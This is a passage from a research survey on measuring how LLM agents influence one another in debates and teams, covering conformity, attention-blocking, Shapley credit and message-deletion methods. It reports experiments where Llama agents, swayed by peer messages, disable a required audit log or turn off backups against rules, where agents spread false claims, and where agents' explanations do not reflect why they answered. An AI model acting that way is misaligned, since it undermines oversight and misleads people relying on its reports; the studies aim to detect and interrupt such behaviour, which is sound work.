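| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

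Labelling text as the receiver's own roughly doubled the odds that Qwen would give the answer in that text, and nearly quadrupled them for Gemma. The text's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Two debates with identical messages could therefore produce different influence graphs if their programs present an agent's earlier answers differently.

*Silent Dissent* tested models against three scripted peers that agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when its own earlier answer was visible and on 89% when the researchers hid it. Hiding the earlier answer also raised the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, from 39% to 73%, and for Gemma, from 25% to 36%. It lowered the rate for Llama from 90% to 71%, so seeing its earlier answer does not always help an agent resist its peers.

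Kumarappan and Mujoo placed the peers' messages in turns that the chat format reserves for the model's own earlier outputs, although the text still attributed them to other models. The model then moved to the wrong answer on 97.75% of questions, compared with 75.75% when the same material came in the user's turn. When three peers were wrong and one was right, the rates were 60.25% and 12.75%. The layout of the conversation also differed between the two versions, so the role may not explain the whole gap.

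When one of three peers dissented and argued for the correct answer, the rate in the user's turn fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. When that peer only stated the correct answer, the rate fell to 13.25%. Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, had found that an ally gave little protection. Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions on which the model was initially confident, which may have made it easier for one peer to help it keep its original answer.

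The bottom three rows of the table concern a peer's reliability and status. A strong record moved every model more than a professor's title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This ordering is sensible because a record on similar questions is better evidence of accuracy than a job title. The title's effect ranged from almost nothing on Llama to 0.79 logits on Gemma.

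A credential may count for more when the receiver has no other information about its peers. Soffer and colleagues found that conformity to a majority with credentials stayed high regardless of the standing they gave the model. Other labels seem to matter less. Gong and colleagues presented the same draft as a teammate's work, as unverified tool output or with no source, and found no clear difference in how often receivers abandoned correct answers.

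### Answers before reasoning

To find out when a receiver changes its answer, Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent flipped its answer, removed everything it had written in that turn, and forced it to answer immediately after reading the prompt. On Qwen, this forced answer matched the agent's eventual answer for 65.4% of the flips in debate and 22.3% of the flips with no peers. The rates were 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma.

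When agents kept their earlier answers, the forced answer matched their final one in 97% to 99% of cases. Few of these agents therefore favored a peer's answer at first and then reasoned their way back to their own.

On Qwen, the researchers also inserted other text before forcing the answer. The table gives the percentage of flips where the forced answer matched the eventual answer.

| Text inserted before the forced answer | Debate | No peers |
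|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Neutral filler | 62.9 | 15.6 |
| The model's reasoning about another question | 52.6 | 48.0 |

Filler left the gap between debate and control intact, so the number of tokens does not explain it. Unrelated reasoning nearly closed the gap, mostly because the control figure rose by 26 points, while the debate figure fell by 13. Batra and colleagues take this as evidence that arbitrary reasoning does not preserve the peers' effect. But an agent with no peers may repeat its previous answer when forced to respond at once, and unrelated text may make it less likely to do so. The low rate without peers would then be an unreliable measure of how often agents settle on a new answer before reasoning.

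A match also doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. An agent might lean toward its peer's answer, check it, and keep it because the check succeeds. To show that the check was irrelevant, one would have to alter the agent's reasoning and see whether its answer stayed the same. The forced answers do show that the peers' messages had often shifted the model toward its new answer before it wrote any explanation.

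### The receiver's explanation as evidence

An explanation written after that point can be a poor guide to the cause, even when it cites the right evidence. Gong and colleagues examined 60 explanations from two of the stronger receivers in cases where a wrong draft had displaced a correct answer. Two annotators almost always agreed that the receiver had cited relevant evidence but still given the draft's wrong answer. A reader who saw the citations could easily conclude that the receiver had based its answer on the evidence.

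Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably stop models from abandoning correct answers. On one set of questions, two of four models abandoned them somewhat less often and the other two more often, but none of the changes were statistically significant.

Models also differ in how often they attribute their agreement to peer pressure. *MAEBE* (2025) reports that Claude did so in about 62.8% of relevant responses, Llama in 42.7%, GPT in 24.8% and Gemini in 0.2%. The paper interprets this as a difference in how the models make decisions, but they may differ only in how they explain their decisions. Gemini may follow its peers as often as Claude does without mentioning them.

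Agents can also refer to their peers often while rarely changing their answers. Over Batra and colleagues' 12-round debates, the share of Llama's responses that referred to peers rose from 39.3% to 60.3%, although few agents were still changing their answers by the end.

An agent's explanation can still suggest what to test. If Agent 1 writes that Agent 2 found an arithmetic error, researchers can remove that error from the discussion and rerun Agent 1 to see whether its answer changes. The result is better evidence of what influenced Agent 1 than its explanation is.

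### Routes inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every position in the text has an internal state, a list of numbers. Attention lets a position draw information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each position's state separately. Researchers can alter these steps to trace how a peer's message affects the model's answer.

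Batra and colleagues blocked attention to disagreeing peers' messages and compared the result with replacing those messages with neutral filler. When no later position could attend to the messages at any layer, blocking moved the margin back 132% as far as filler did in Llama and 117% as far in Gemma. The researchers interpret both results as removing the peers' whole influence. In Qwen, blocking moved the margin back only 80% as far as filler did.

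Qwen is a hybrid model in which only 8 of 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 carry earlier text forward in a running summary that the block does not affect. The remaining fifth of the influence probably travels through that summary, though one hybrid model is weak evidence for a general rule. In a separate test, information about a peer's track record also left its original position at later layers in Qwen than in Llama.

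Blocking attention to the peers' messages only from the position where the model gives its answer removed about 20% to 30% of their influence. Most of the influence must therefore pass through positions between the messages and the answer. An influence graph based only on what the answer position attends to would miss this route, even in a model that uses ordinary attention throughout.

Kumarappan and Mujoo used a different method, activation patching, to find the layers where peers affect the answer in Llama-3.1-8B:

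1. They ran the model on the question alone and saved the final position's internal state at each layer.
2. They ran it again with three peers arguing for a wrong answer, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764.
3. At one layer of the second run, they replaced the final position's state with the one saved from the first, then let the model finish.

Replacing the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. It restored 28.9% of the lost probability at layer 14, 66.8% at layer 16, and about 97% from layer 18 onward. Since the replacement already works at layer 18 of 32, the final position takes in nearly all of the peers' influence before then. Success only near the last layer would be less informative, because little of the calculation remains there and a replacement would restore the answer almost automatically. In further tests, attention accounted for the effect,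 and the MLPs made no detectable contribution.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. In Batra and colleagues' test on the same model, most of the information about a peer's track record had already reached other positions by layer 12. Intermediate positions may collect information from a message in the early layers, and the final position may then draw on them in layers 14 to 18. However, the studies used different prompts, and neither traced information all the way from the message to the final position.

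Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested whether training on human feedback causes this deference, as Du and colleagues had suspected. They compared four families of models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On questions both versions could answer, the text predictor deferred at least as often as the assistant in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one comparison, training reduced Qwen's rate from 92.0% to 37.9%. Feedback training may still strengthen deference in other settings, but it can't be the main source here.

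When Kumarappan and Mujoo restored 100 of the model's internal features to their usual values, the probability of the peers' answer fell by 21.9 points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the lost probability went to other wrong options. They conclude that pressure suppresses the features involved in ordinary reasoning, but the small gain for the correct answer suggests that restoring those features only partly undoes the effect.

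*Silent Dissent* had more success in some models. It tested agents that had given in to their peers but still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Strengthening that fact in the internal state made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Strengthening an unrelated fact did so in 8% and 9%, respectively. Strengthening the intermediate fact had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The researchers chose the most effective strength after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate the effect.

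Reading a model's internal state can mislead in both directions. In an early control for *Silent Dissent*, the researchers told agents to report a particular answer whatever they thought. The researchers knew that each agent's own answer differed from the one it reported, but in 1,000 cases their readout of the answer letter never ranked the agent's own answer first. Failing to find an agent's old answer therefore doesn't prove that the agent has been persuaded.

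Conversely, a readout can score well without detecting the concept it was built for. Batra and colleagues built readouts for emotional and moral concepts from randomly shuffled labels. Some still separated moral from knowledge questions with a score of up to 0.993, where chance would give 0.5, because the internal states already differed by topic. Even a real signal may have little effect on the answer. A readout of Qwen's internal state distinguished professors from ordinary people with a score of 0.85, yet the title of professor barely changed the model's choice.

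All of these internal experiments use fairly small models. Batra and colleagues tested three models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters, and the largest model in *Silent Dissent* has 27 billion. We don't know whether peers influence much larger models by the same routes, especially since the three models in the attention test already differed from one another. Editing a message requires only the ability to prompt a model, so Gong and colleagues could include larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6.

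### Agreement without independence

Batra and colleagues also measured how this influence changes a group's answers. They excluded questions where any agent's answer was unreadable from their accuracy figures. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, and including those questions would have made debate appear to improve accuracy by about three points over the first vote.

| Group result | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
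|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after three rounds, compared with a vote on first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with no peers | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Unanimous after 12 rounds of debate, initially disputed questions | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous after 12 rounds with no peers, same questions | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

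Llama's overall gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. Unanimous errors became more common in all three models. On Llama, the share of questions with unanimous errors rose from 11.8% without peers to 19.2% with debate.

When the agents began with a two-to-one split and later all agreed, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. This preserved many correct answers but also reinforced mistakes. When the initial majority was wrong, all three Qwen agents ended on that wrong answer in 76% of cases after debate, compared with 54% without peers. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%.

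To estimate how much independent evidence the final answers contain, Batra and colleagues apply the earlier formula for correlated voters to a group of three:

effective independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' being correct, so a group that is always right or wrong together counts as one voter.

On questions where the agents initially disagreed, 12 rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, versus 1.70 to 2.10 when agents reconsidered alone. The correlation in the formula was at least 0.90 with debate and below 0.40 without it. Choosing questions with initial disagreement makes the agents look more independent than they usually are. Across all questions with a reference answer, three rounds left 1.07 effective voters with debate and 1.27 to 1.62 when agents reconsidered alone.

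A low number of effective voters means that the agents' final agreement adds little confirmation. It does not by itself show that debate did harm, because the group would also end up with one effective voter if one agent found the right answer and persuaded the other two every time.

Like most comparisons of live debates, these experiments do not separate the influence of each sender. When a lone dissenter switched to the answer its two peers already shared, it had read two messages supporting that answer, and Batra and colleagues edited or blocked both at once.

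## Assigning credit to particular messages and agents

An influence graph needs a separate arrow from each peer. To weight the arrows, researchers rerun the receiving agent with different combinations of messages and divide the overall effect among the senders. This division is difficult because a message's effect often depends on which other messages the receiver has read.

### Deleting one message at a time

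The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one message from the prompt and reruns the receiver. The message's score is the resulting drop in the probability of B.

Suppose that Agent 1 in the three-agent debate answers A when alone, and switches to B if it reads a message from Agent 2, Agent 3 or both. When it reads both, deleting just one leaves its answer at B because the other is still there, so both messages score 0. The graph then has no arrow into Agent 1, although Agent 1 would not have switched without its peers. This redundancy is likely to be common in debates, since agents repeat arguments they have just read.

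Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If Agent 2 supplies one premise, Agent 3 supplies another, and Agent 1 switches only when it has both, deleting either message prevents the switch. Each message therefore scores 1, and the scores sum to 2 even though only one switch occurred.

The reverse test shows the receiver one message at a time. It detects redundant messages, because each one changes the receiver's answer on its own, but it assigns no credit to two premises that change the answer only when combined.

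### The Shapley value

A formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation avoids both errors. If the messages reached the receiver one at a time, each could be credited with the change that occurs when it arrives. A message's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders of arrival.

Two redundant messages can arrive in two orders. In each order, the first message causes the switch and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each message a Shapley value of 1/2.

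Suppose Agent 1 switches its answer only if it reads message A together with either B or C. The three messages can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Message that produces the switch |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Message A produces the switch in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3. B and C each produce it in one order, so each gets 1/6. Leave-one-out would give A a score of 1 and B and C scores of 0.

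With probabilities instead of all-or-nothing switches, the calculation is the same. If v(S) is the probability that the receiver answers B after reading only the messages in S, then

Shapley value of message i = average over all orders of [v(messages before i, and i) − v(messages before i)]

The values always add up to the total effect of all the messages, which makes them natural weights for arrows. But they don't show how the messages combined. Two redundant messages get 1/2 each, and so do two messages that the receiver needs together. To prevent the switch, one would have to delete both messages in the first case but only one in the second.

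The weights also depend on what counts as one message. Suppose Agent 2 wrote both A and B in the example above, and Agent 3 wrote C. Adding up the values of each agent's messages gives Agent 2 an arrow of 5/6 and Agent 3 an arrow of 1/6. If we instead treat everything Agent 2 wrote as a single unit, that unit is enough to produce the switch and C alone is not, so the arrows become 1 and 0. Both calculations are correct, so researchers have to report which one they used.

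### Searching for combinations

Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, looks for the combinations directly. The method, Collective Dependence Analysis, takes one decision by one agent and finds sets of messages that were enough to support it, or whose removal would have undone it. It measures support, h, as the base-2 logarithm of the odds of the chosen action over a specified alternative. For a set of messages M,

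necessity of message i = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency of message i = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

Necessity is leave-one-out on a logarithmic scale, and sufficiency is the reverse test. The agent's instructions stay in the prompt in both tests. Chidichimo limits h to between 0 and 4 bits, where 4 bits means odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. An action with a probability of 97% therefore has the same support as one with 99.9%.

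The search has five steps.

1. Score every message for necessity and sufficiency.
2. Start with all the messages deleted and restore them one at a time, undoing any restoration that brings back too much support. The messages still missing at the end form a set whose removal undoes the decision.
3. Start again with no messages and add them until support returns, then drop any that turn out to be unneeded. The remainder is enough to support the decision.
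4. Put at most eight messages from these steps on a shortlist and test every combination of them, up to 256, with the other messages left in place.
5. Report the smallest deletion that works, along with an explanatory group of all the messages that belong to some minimal sufficient set or minimal deletion.

A set of messages counts as sufficient if it supplies at least 70% of the support that the messages added, and a deletion works if it removes at least that much. The two searches complement each other. When message A is needed along with either B or C, the first search can end by deleting B and C, and the second by keeping A and B. Only the test of combinations shows that deleting A alone would have been enough.

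The results fall into four main types of dependence. The scores in the table follow from assuming that each message either produces the switch or doesn't.

| Type | What produces the switch | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Smallest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | A | 1 | 1 | A |
| Joint | A and B together | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | A or B |
| Redundant | A or B | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | A and B |
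| Mixed | A with B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | A |

### Planted messages

Chidichimo tested the method on 2,520 generated conversations of 10, 30 or 50 messages, in which some messages supported an action the rules prohibited, such as turning off backups. Llama-3.3-70B made the decisions. In 1,670 conversations, it favored the prohibited action and the messages had increased its support for that action.

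In these cases, the agent broke the rule 93% of the time with the full conversation and 6% of the time after the selected deletions. Deleting the same number of messages at random lowered the rate to 88%, and deleting just the most necessary message lowered it to 45%. The gap between the selected deletions and the single deletion was widest when three messages were interchangeable. Deleting the most necessary one left the rate at 99%, while the selected deletions lowered it to 10%.

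Identifying the planted messages was harder than undoing their effect. The table shows how often three methods identified exactly the planted group. The first percentage in each cell is for the two kinds of task that Chidichimo used to set the thresholds, and the second is for two new kinds.

| Planted messages | Leave-one-out ranking | Shapley sampling | Collective Dependence Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
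| One sufficient message | 95 / 73 | 100 / 99 | 92 / 90 |
| Two needed together | 71 / 44 | 61 / 62 | 77 / 62 |
| Three needed together | 32 / 0 | 28 / 25 | 68 / 0 |
| Two redundant | 0 / 12 | 79 / 89 | 87 / 65 |
| Three redundant | 1 / 1 | 37 / 52 | 92 / 73 |
| Mixed | 5 / 3 | 21 / 28 | 62 / 35 |
| Relayed in another message | 68 / 81 | 90 / 98 | 64 / 70 |

Leave-one-out almost never found redundant groups, as the theory predicts. Shapley sampling, which estimates the values from randomly chosen combinations, did slightly better than Collective Dependence Analysis on the new tasks overall (74% against 69%). It had the advantage of being given the number of messages to name, but it was limited to the same number of model evaluations, which is too few for precise estimates in a long conversation. When Chidichimo deleted the messages that Shapley sampling ranked highest, 21% of the violations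 remained.

The results are weakest for conversations where three messages were needed together. Llama failed to combine the three facts in most of these conversations, so 83% of the conversations did not qualify, and the figures for new tasks come from four cases.

Even a complete search may not produce a unique explanation. Chidichimo scored all 1,024 combinations of messages for 225 of the ten-message conversations. The method had found a deletion of the smallest possible size in all but one conversation. In 52% of them, however, other minimal deletions included messages outside the reported group. A message that nobody planted as support can also matter. In 3 of 19 conversations with one supposedly sufficient message, that message was not enough without some of the surrounding chatter.

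A much simpler method, having GPT-6 Astra read each transcript without any reruns, was the best at identifying the planted messages. Astra named exactly the planted group in 2,516 of the 2,520 conversations. Identifying planted messages isn't quite the same as tracing influence, because a careful reader can pick out the messages relevant to backups whether or not they influenced anyone. Within these conversations, Astra predicted whether Llama would actually break the rule no better than chance.

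The distinction mattered more when the agents wrote their own messages. In a simulated software deployment, Llama agents disabled a required audit log in 503 of 2,400 decisions, and 485 of these violations qualified for analysis. Collective Dependence Analysis classed 61% of them as redundant, 17% as mixed and 5% as joint. Deleting the messages it selected, an average of 2.7, lowered the violation rate from 98% to 9%. Deleting the messages Astra selected lowered the rate by the same amount but removed twice as many messages, although the agents then made the right decision about the deployment more often (89% against 79%). When Astra was asked for the smallest effective deletion, it selected fewer messages, and the violation rate fell to 16%.

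In the redundant cases, the violation rate was still 93% after deleting only the most necessary message. These agents weren't scripted to repeat one another, so redundancy evidently occurs outside constructed examples too. A leave-one-out graph would have missed most of the influence in the majority of these decisions.

### False beliefs and game votes

Chidichimo also analyzed logs from Terrarium, a test environment in which agents schedule meetings through shared message boards. Some agents had falsely claimed that a participant was traveling all week. In 220 qualifying cases, another agent came to believe this claim. Llama scored the messages, and Chidichimo then asked the question again of the models that had been misled, mostly GPT-4.1 mini and Kimi K2.

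| What the agent read | False answers |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 58% |
| All but the most necessary message | 50% |
| All but a random set of the same size as the selected one | 41% |
| All but the selected messages | 2% |

The selected deletions also raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 80%. Of the 220 cases, 188 were redundant and none were joint, so the false belief usually depended on the claim being repeated.

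These results required deleting about half the messages, an average of 8.2 from conversations averaging 16.8. The elaborate search wasn't essential here, since ranking messages by their separate necessity and sufficiency scores and deleting the same number from the top left only 4% false answers. However, the ranking can't determine how many messages to delete, so that number came from the full search. In the deployment task, the same shortcut left 49% of violations in place.

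All of the agents had originally given the false answer, but they gave it only 58% of the time when they read the full conversation again. Some of the original false answers were therefore partly due to chance.

In the game Among Us, crewmates try to identify and vote out the impostors among them. Chidichimo examined crewmates' votes in recorded games between language models, including votes against impostors and mistaken votes against other crewmates. The analysis could delete up to four lines of observations, including other players' statements, as well as the voter's own earlier reasoning and memory.

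| Vote | Repeated with full context | Repeated after the selected deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 130 qualifying cases | 89% | 39% |
| Correct, 266 qualifying cases | 92% | 54% |

The deletions disrupted correct votes nearly as much as wrong ones. A measure of influence should show this, because correct votes also depend on what the voter has read. A large effect therefore doesn't mean that the influence was bad. After the deletions in the wrong-vote cases, 63% of the new votes still went to a crewmate and 31% went to an impostor. Only 19% of those deletions included anything an impostor had said, so much of the support for wrong votes came from honest players or the voter's own notes.

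Deleting only the most necessary item left 60% of the wrong votes in place, and 99% of those in the 31 redundant cases. Fewer than half of the recorded wrong votes qualified for analysis. If the rest stay unchanged, the deletions lower the rate of repeated wrong votes from 71% to 49%.

The game also shows that explanations based on sampled answers can be unstable. The agents reasoned before voting, so Chidichimo couldn't use the model's probabilities and instead estimated support from ten sampled votes for each combination. A repeat analysis of 40 of the wrong votes, using new samples, selected the same deletion in only 41% to 63% of the cases that qualified both times. The type of dependence matched in about half. An influence graph based on one such analysis could easily have different arrows if the analysis were repeated.

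### Removing agents in different ways

Some studies give credit to whole agents, for their effect on the group's result rather than on one receiver's answer. This raises a further problem, since there are several ways to take an agent out of a team. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four:

- deleting the agent;
- asking a separate model to estimate what would happen without the agent;
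- keeping the agent's role but running it on a different model;
- rewriting the agent's instructions with an automatic optimizer.

The tests used teams of four or five GPT-5.4 agents, some with an additional coordinator, on planning, office work, web research and programming. The agents had different jobs, unlike the copies of a model in a typical debate, which all do the same job.

Agents that ranked high under one method often ranked low under another. In every team with a coordinator, the coordinator had the highest Shapley value under deletion, at 16 to 34 percentage points of task success. Running the coordinator on a different model changed success by no more than 4 points in either direction, so the teams needed a coordinator but hardly depended on which model filled the role. Similarly, in the programming teams without a coordinator, the one agent allowed to write code had a value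 of more than 60 points under deletion, but giving it better instructions added only 2 or 3 points.

Estimating the result without rerunning the team took little compute but was unreliable. On the planning tasks, the model's predictions about individual cases disagreed with the results of actually removing agents 30% to 52% of the time, usually because the model predicted success for a smaller team that failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate. For web-research agents that worked without communicating, every model tested ranked the possible teams in nearly reverse order, with correlations below −0.7.

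Lu and colleagues report results more favorable to leave-one-out than the earlier examples. Its rankings of agents usually resembled those from Shapley values, with average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on how the researchers changed the agents. Using leave-one-out to choose which agents to change gave nearly the same results as using Shapley values. The two methods agreed most when the team had one indispensable agent, which any method will find.

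Leave-one-out scores matched Shapley values much less closely in the office-work teams, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.50. Two agents there had the same job, so leave-one-out gave near-zero scores to most of the team, while the Shapley value also counted what agents added to smaller teams. A debate among copies of one model looks more like this case than like a team with one programmer, so the closer match found in other teams probably doesn't carry over to such debates.

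The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. In a team of medical agents, replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised a score for ethical reasoning by 6 points. For an influence graph, the outcome is a particular receiver's answer, and an agent that affected the group's result may not have affected that receiver.

### Resampling a message instead of deleting it

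Deleting a message can produce a conversation that would never occur. If Agent 3 wrote "I agree with Agent 2" and we delete Agent 2's message, the receiver sees a reply to a message that isn't there. The receiver's answer may change because the argument is missing or because the conversation no longer makes sense. Shapley values are computed from many such edited conversations, some with most of the messages deleted.

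In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with a method called C3, which replaces a message with another that the same agent could have written.

1. Return to the point just before the agent wrote its message, with the earlier history unchanged.
2. Have the agent write several alternative messages from the same prompt.
3. Insert each alternative and let the rest of the team finish, several times.
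4. Compare the average result after one message with the average after the others.

Suppose Agent 1 answers B in three of four reruns after reading Agent 2's original message. With three alternative messages, it answers B in two, one and zero of four reruns. The average rate for the alternatives is 0.25, so the original message gets credit for 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

C3 was designed for training, so it measures effects on the team's reward rather than on a receiver's answer, but the same comparison works for either. In tests with two small Qwen3 models, one planning and the other solving, a ranking of the alternatives based on four reruns each had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference ranking based on 16 reruns each. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73. A model trained on the same runs to predict each message's value reached only 0.29.

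Chen and colleagues also prove that deleting a message changes what later agents read, which introduces an error that more reruns cannot reduce. Within any one message slot, the error is the same for every alternative, so it does not change their ranking. But it can differ between slots, so it can distort an influence graph, which compares messages from different agents at different points.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. C3 compares a message with what its sender would typically have written, while deletion compares it with no message. If Agent 2 argues for B every time we resample it, all the alternatives have about the same effect as the original message, which therefore scores near zero under C3. Agent 1 may still have switched only because Agent 2 spoke. Under the definition of influence as the difference a message makes to the receiver, deletion is the right comparison,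 even if the edited prompt makes the result less reliable. C3 is better for finding out whether something particular to this message mattered. Replacing the message with neutral filler, as Qian did, is a compromise between the two.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also uses silence as the comparison, but in a more natural way. In its two-agent setup, one agent thinks and the other solves, and the baseline is the solver's result when it works from the question alone. This is an ordinary task for the solver, unlike reading a conversation with a message missing. The no-peer control in a debate has the same advantage, but it can't separate one peer's influence from another's.

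All of these reruns require a record of everything that affects what happens next. In a debate, the messages and prompts are usually enough. An agent that browses a changing website or keeps an unrecorded memory can't be restored to the same point, so C3 offers no guarantee in that case. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rate reruns as stronger evidence than signs of progress or links between messages and later text, but with the same reservation about hidden state and irreversible actions.

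### Influence through another agent

Suppose Agent 2 writes an argument for B, Agent 3 reads it and repeats it, and Agent 1 reads both messages and switches to B. Either message alone would have made Agent 1 switch. If we remove Agent 2's message to measure its influence, how much credit Agent 2 gets depends on whether we keep Agent 3's message as it was or let Agent 3 respond again without having read the argument.

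| Method | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one message, keep the other as written | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, with both messages as written | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Delete one message and rerun everyone who read it | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, deleting Agent 2's message means that Agent 3 never sees the argument, so it writes something else and Agent 1 keeps its answer. Deleting Agent 3's message still has no effect, because Agent 1 can read the argument in Agent 2's message. Agent 3 resembles a late follower in an informational cascade.

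The first two methods measure direct influence on the receiver, and the third also includes influence that passes through other agents. Direct influence is enough to identify what Agent 1 responded to, but finding the origin of a mistake requires a measure that includes relayed influence. C3 reruns everything after the chosen message, so its scores include relayed effects. In a graph of these scores, an arrow from Agent 2 to Agent 1 may represent influence that reached Agent 1 entirely through Agent 3.

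Chidichimo traces relays one step back without rerunning the whole conversation. The method takes a message that supported the decision, deletes earlier messages from what that message's author had read, and measures how much less likely the author's exact words become. In conversations with planted relays, the sources it found included both planted messages 97% of the time but were exactly those two only 20% of the time. It tends to include extra messages because a reply has many parts, and an earlier message may explain a greeting or a side remark rather than the part that supported the decision.

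For the planted relays, Chidichimo also deleted the traced sources and had the relaying agent write its message again. The violation rate fell to 5%, close to the 7% reached by deleting messages directly from what the deciding agent read. In the deployment task, the explanation for 74% of the violations included a message from another agent. The rest seemed to depend only on the deciding agent's own earlier posts. Tracing those posts back one step raised the share of violations linked to another agent to 95%. Nobody tested these links with reruns, so they show where the text probably came from but not whether the earlier message changed the final decision.

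### Cost and long conversations

An ordinary debate is small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. In one round, a receiver with four peers could see any of 16 combinations of their messages, so calculating the values for five receivers takes 80 sets of reruns. With 50 separate messages, there are about a quadrillion combinations, so researchers have to sample or search.

Collective Dependence Analysis needs at most 258 evaluations, plus six for each message. Each evaluation also has to process more text as the conversation gets longer. The table gives the average computation Chidichimo reports for one decision, using a 70-billion-parameter model on a single high-end processor.

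| Messages | Evaluations | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 12,000 | 7 seconds |
| 50 | 206 | 143,000 | 1 minute |
| 100 | 351 | 334,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| 200 | 663 | 1.07 million | 8 minutes |
| 500 | 1,508 | 4.64 million | 43 minutes |

The method was also less accurate in longer conversations, naming the exact planted group in 69% of the qualifying 100-message conversations and 43% of those with 200. At 200 messages, its deletions no longer covered all three copies of a redundant message, and the agent still broke the rule 66% of the time in those cases. Only three of the 500-message conversations qualified, which is too few to judge accuracy at that length.

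Rerunning whole teams costs more than having a model imagine each agent's removal. For 100 web-research questions, Lu and colleagues spent about $1,417 per type of team to test every combination of agents and $513 for leave-one-out, while the estimates from imagined removals cost about $5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the cost of C3 grows with both the length of the record and the number of messages.

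Much of this computation is needed because rerun results are noisy. Under the formula in *The Trace Is the State*, a C3 score based on four alternatives with four reruns each has one third the variance of a single result. If each rerun is about equally likely to end in A or B, the score's standard deviation is 0.29, so sixteen reruns would not reliably distinguish an influence of 0.30 from none. Researchers avoid this source of noise when they can read the model's probabilities directly, but only for an answer the receiver gives without reasoning first.

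Full resampling would be too slow during training, so *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) approximates it by hiding one step of a conversation and measuring how the probability of the next step changes. A single measurement could reflect the step's wording rather than its idea, so the method averages over steps with similar meanings from other runs. An earlier version of the test, which blocked attention to a step, showed that one of two agents had come to contribute little after joint training, often just summarizing or copying its partner. Both tests measure only the effect on the next step, so a message that the next speaker ignores will get little credit even if a later agent acts on it.

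## Inferring influence from the record alone

Researchers can't always rerun a debate, for instance because one of the models has been withdrawn. They then can't run deletion tests, and their only evidence is the record of what each agent wrote and when. One way to estimate influence from the record is to assume a rule for how agents revise their opinions, then find the weights that make the rule reproduce the debate.

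### Opinions as weighted averages

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest rule of this kind in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of its neighbors, the agents it reads. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added a constant pull toward the opinion each agent started with. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use a version that covers both rules:

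new opinion = γ × starting opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbors' opinions]

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness and 1 − α is its agreeableness. The weights on its neighbors sum to one. Setting γ to zero gives DeGroot's rule.

Suppose three agents give answer B probabilities of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.60. Each has an α of 0.5 and weights its two peers equally. Agent 1's peers average 0.70, so under DeGroot's rule it moves halfway to that average, to 0.45. If it also has a stubbornness of 0.2, it moves instead to 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.40.

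| Agent | Start | DeGroot, after one round | Friedkin–Johnsen, after one round | DeGroot, eventually | Friedkin–Johnsen, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

After one round, stubbornness looks the same as slow movement, because each agent entered that round with its current opinion equal to its starting one. Over more rounds, agents in DeGroot's model approach complete agreement, while the stubborn agents settle with some disagreement left.

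The weights define an influence graph. Agent 2's opinion makes up 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 of Agent 1's next opinion, so the arrow from Agent 2 to Agent 1 has a weight of 0.20. Agent 2's starting opinion makes up a larger share of Agent 1's final opinion, 0.25, because influence accumulates over the rounds and some of it passes through Agent 3. These figures measure causal influence only if the agents actually follow the rule.

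### Weights fitted to debates

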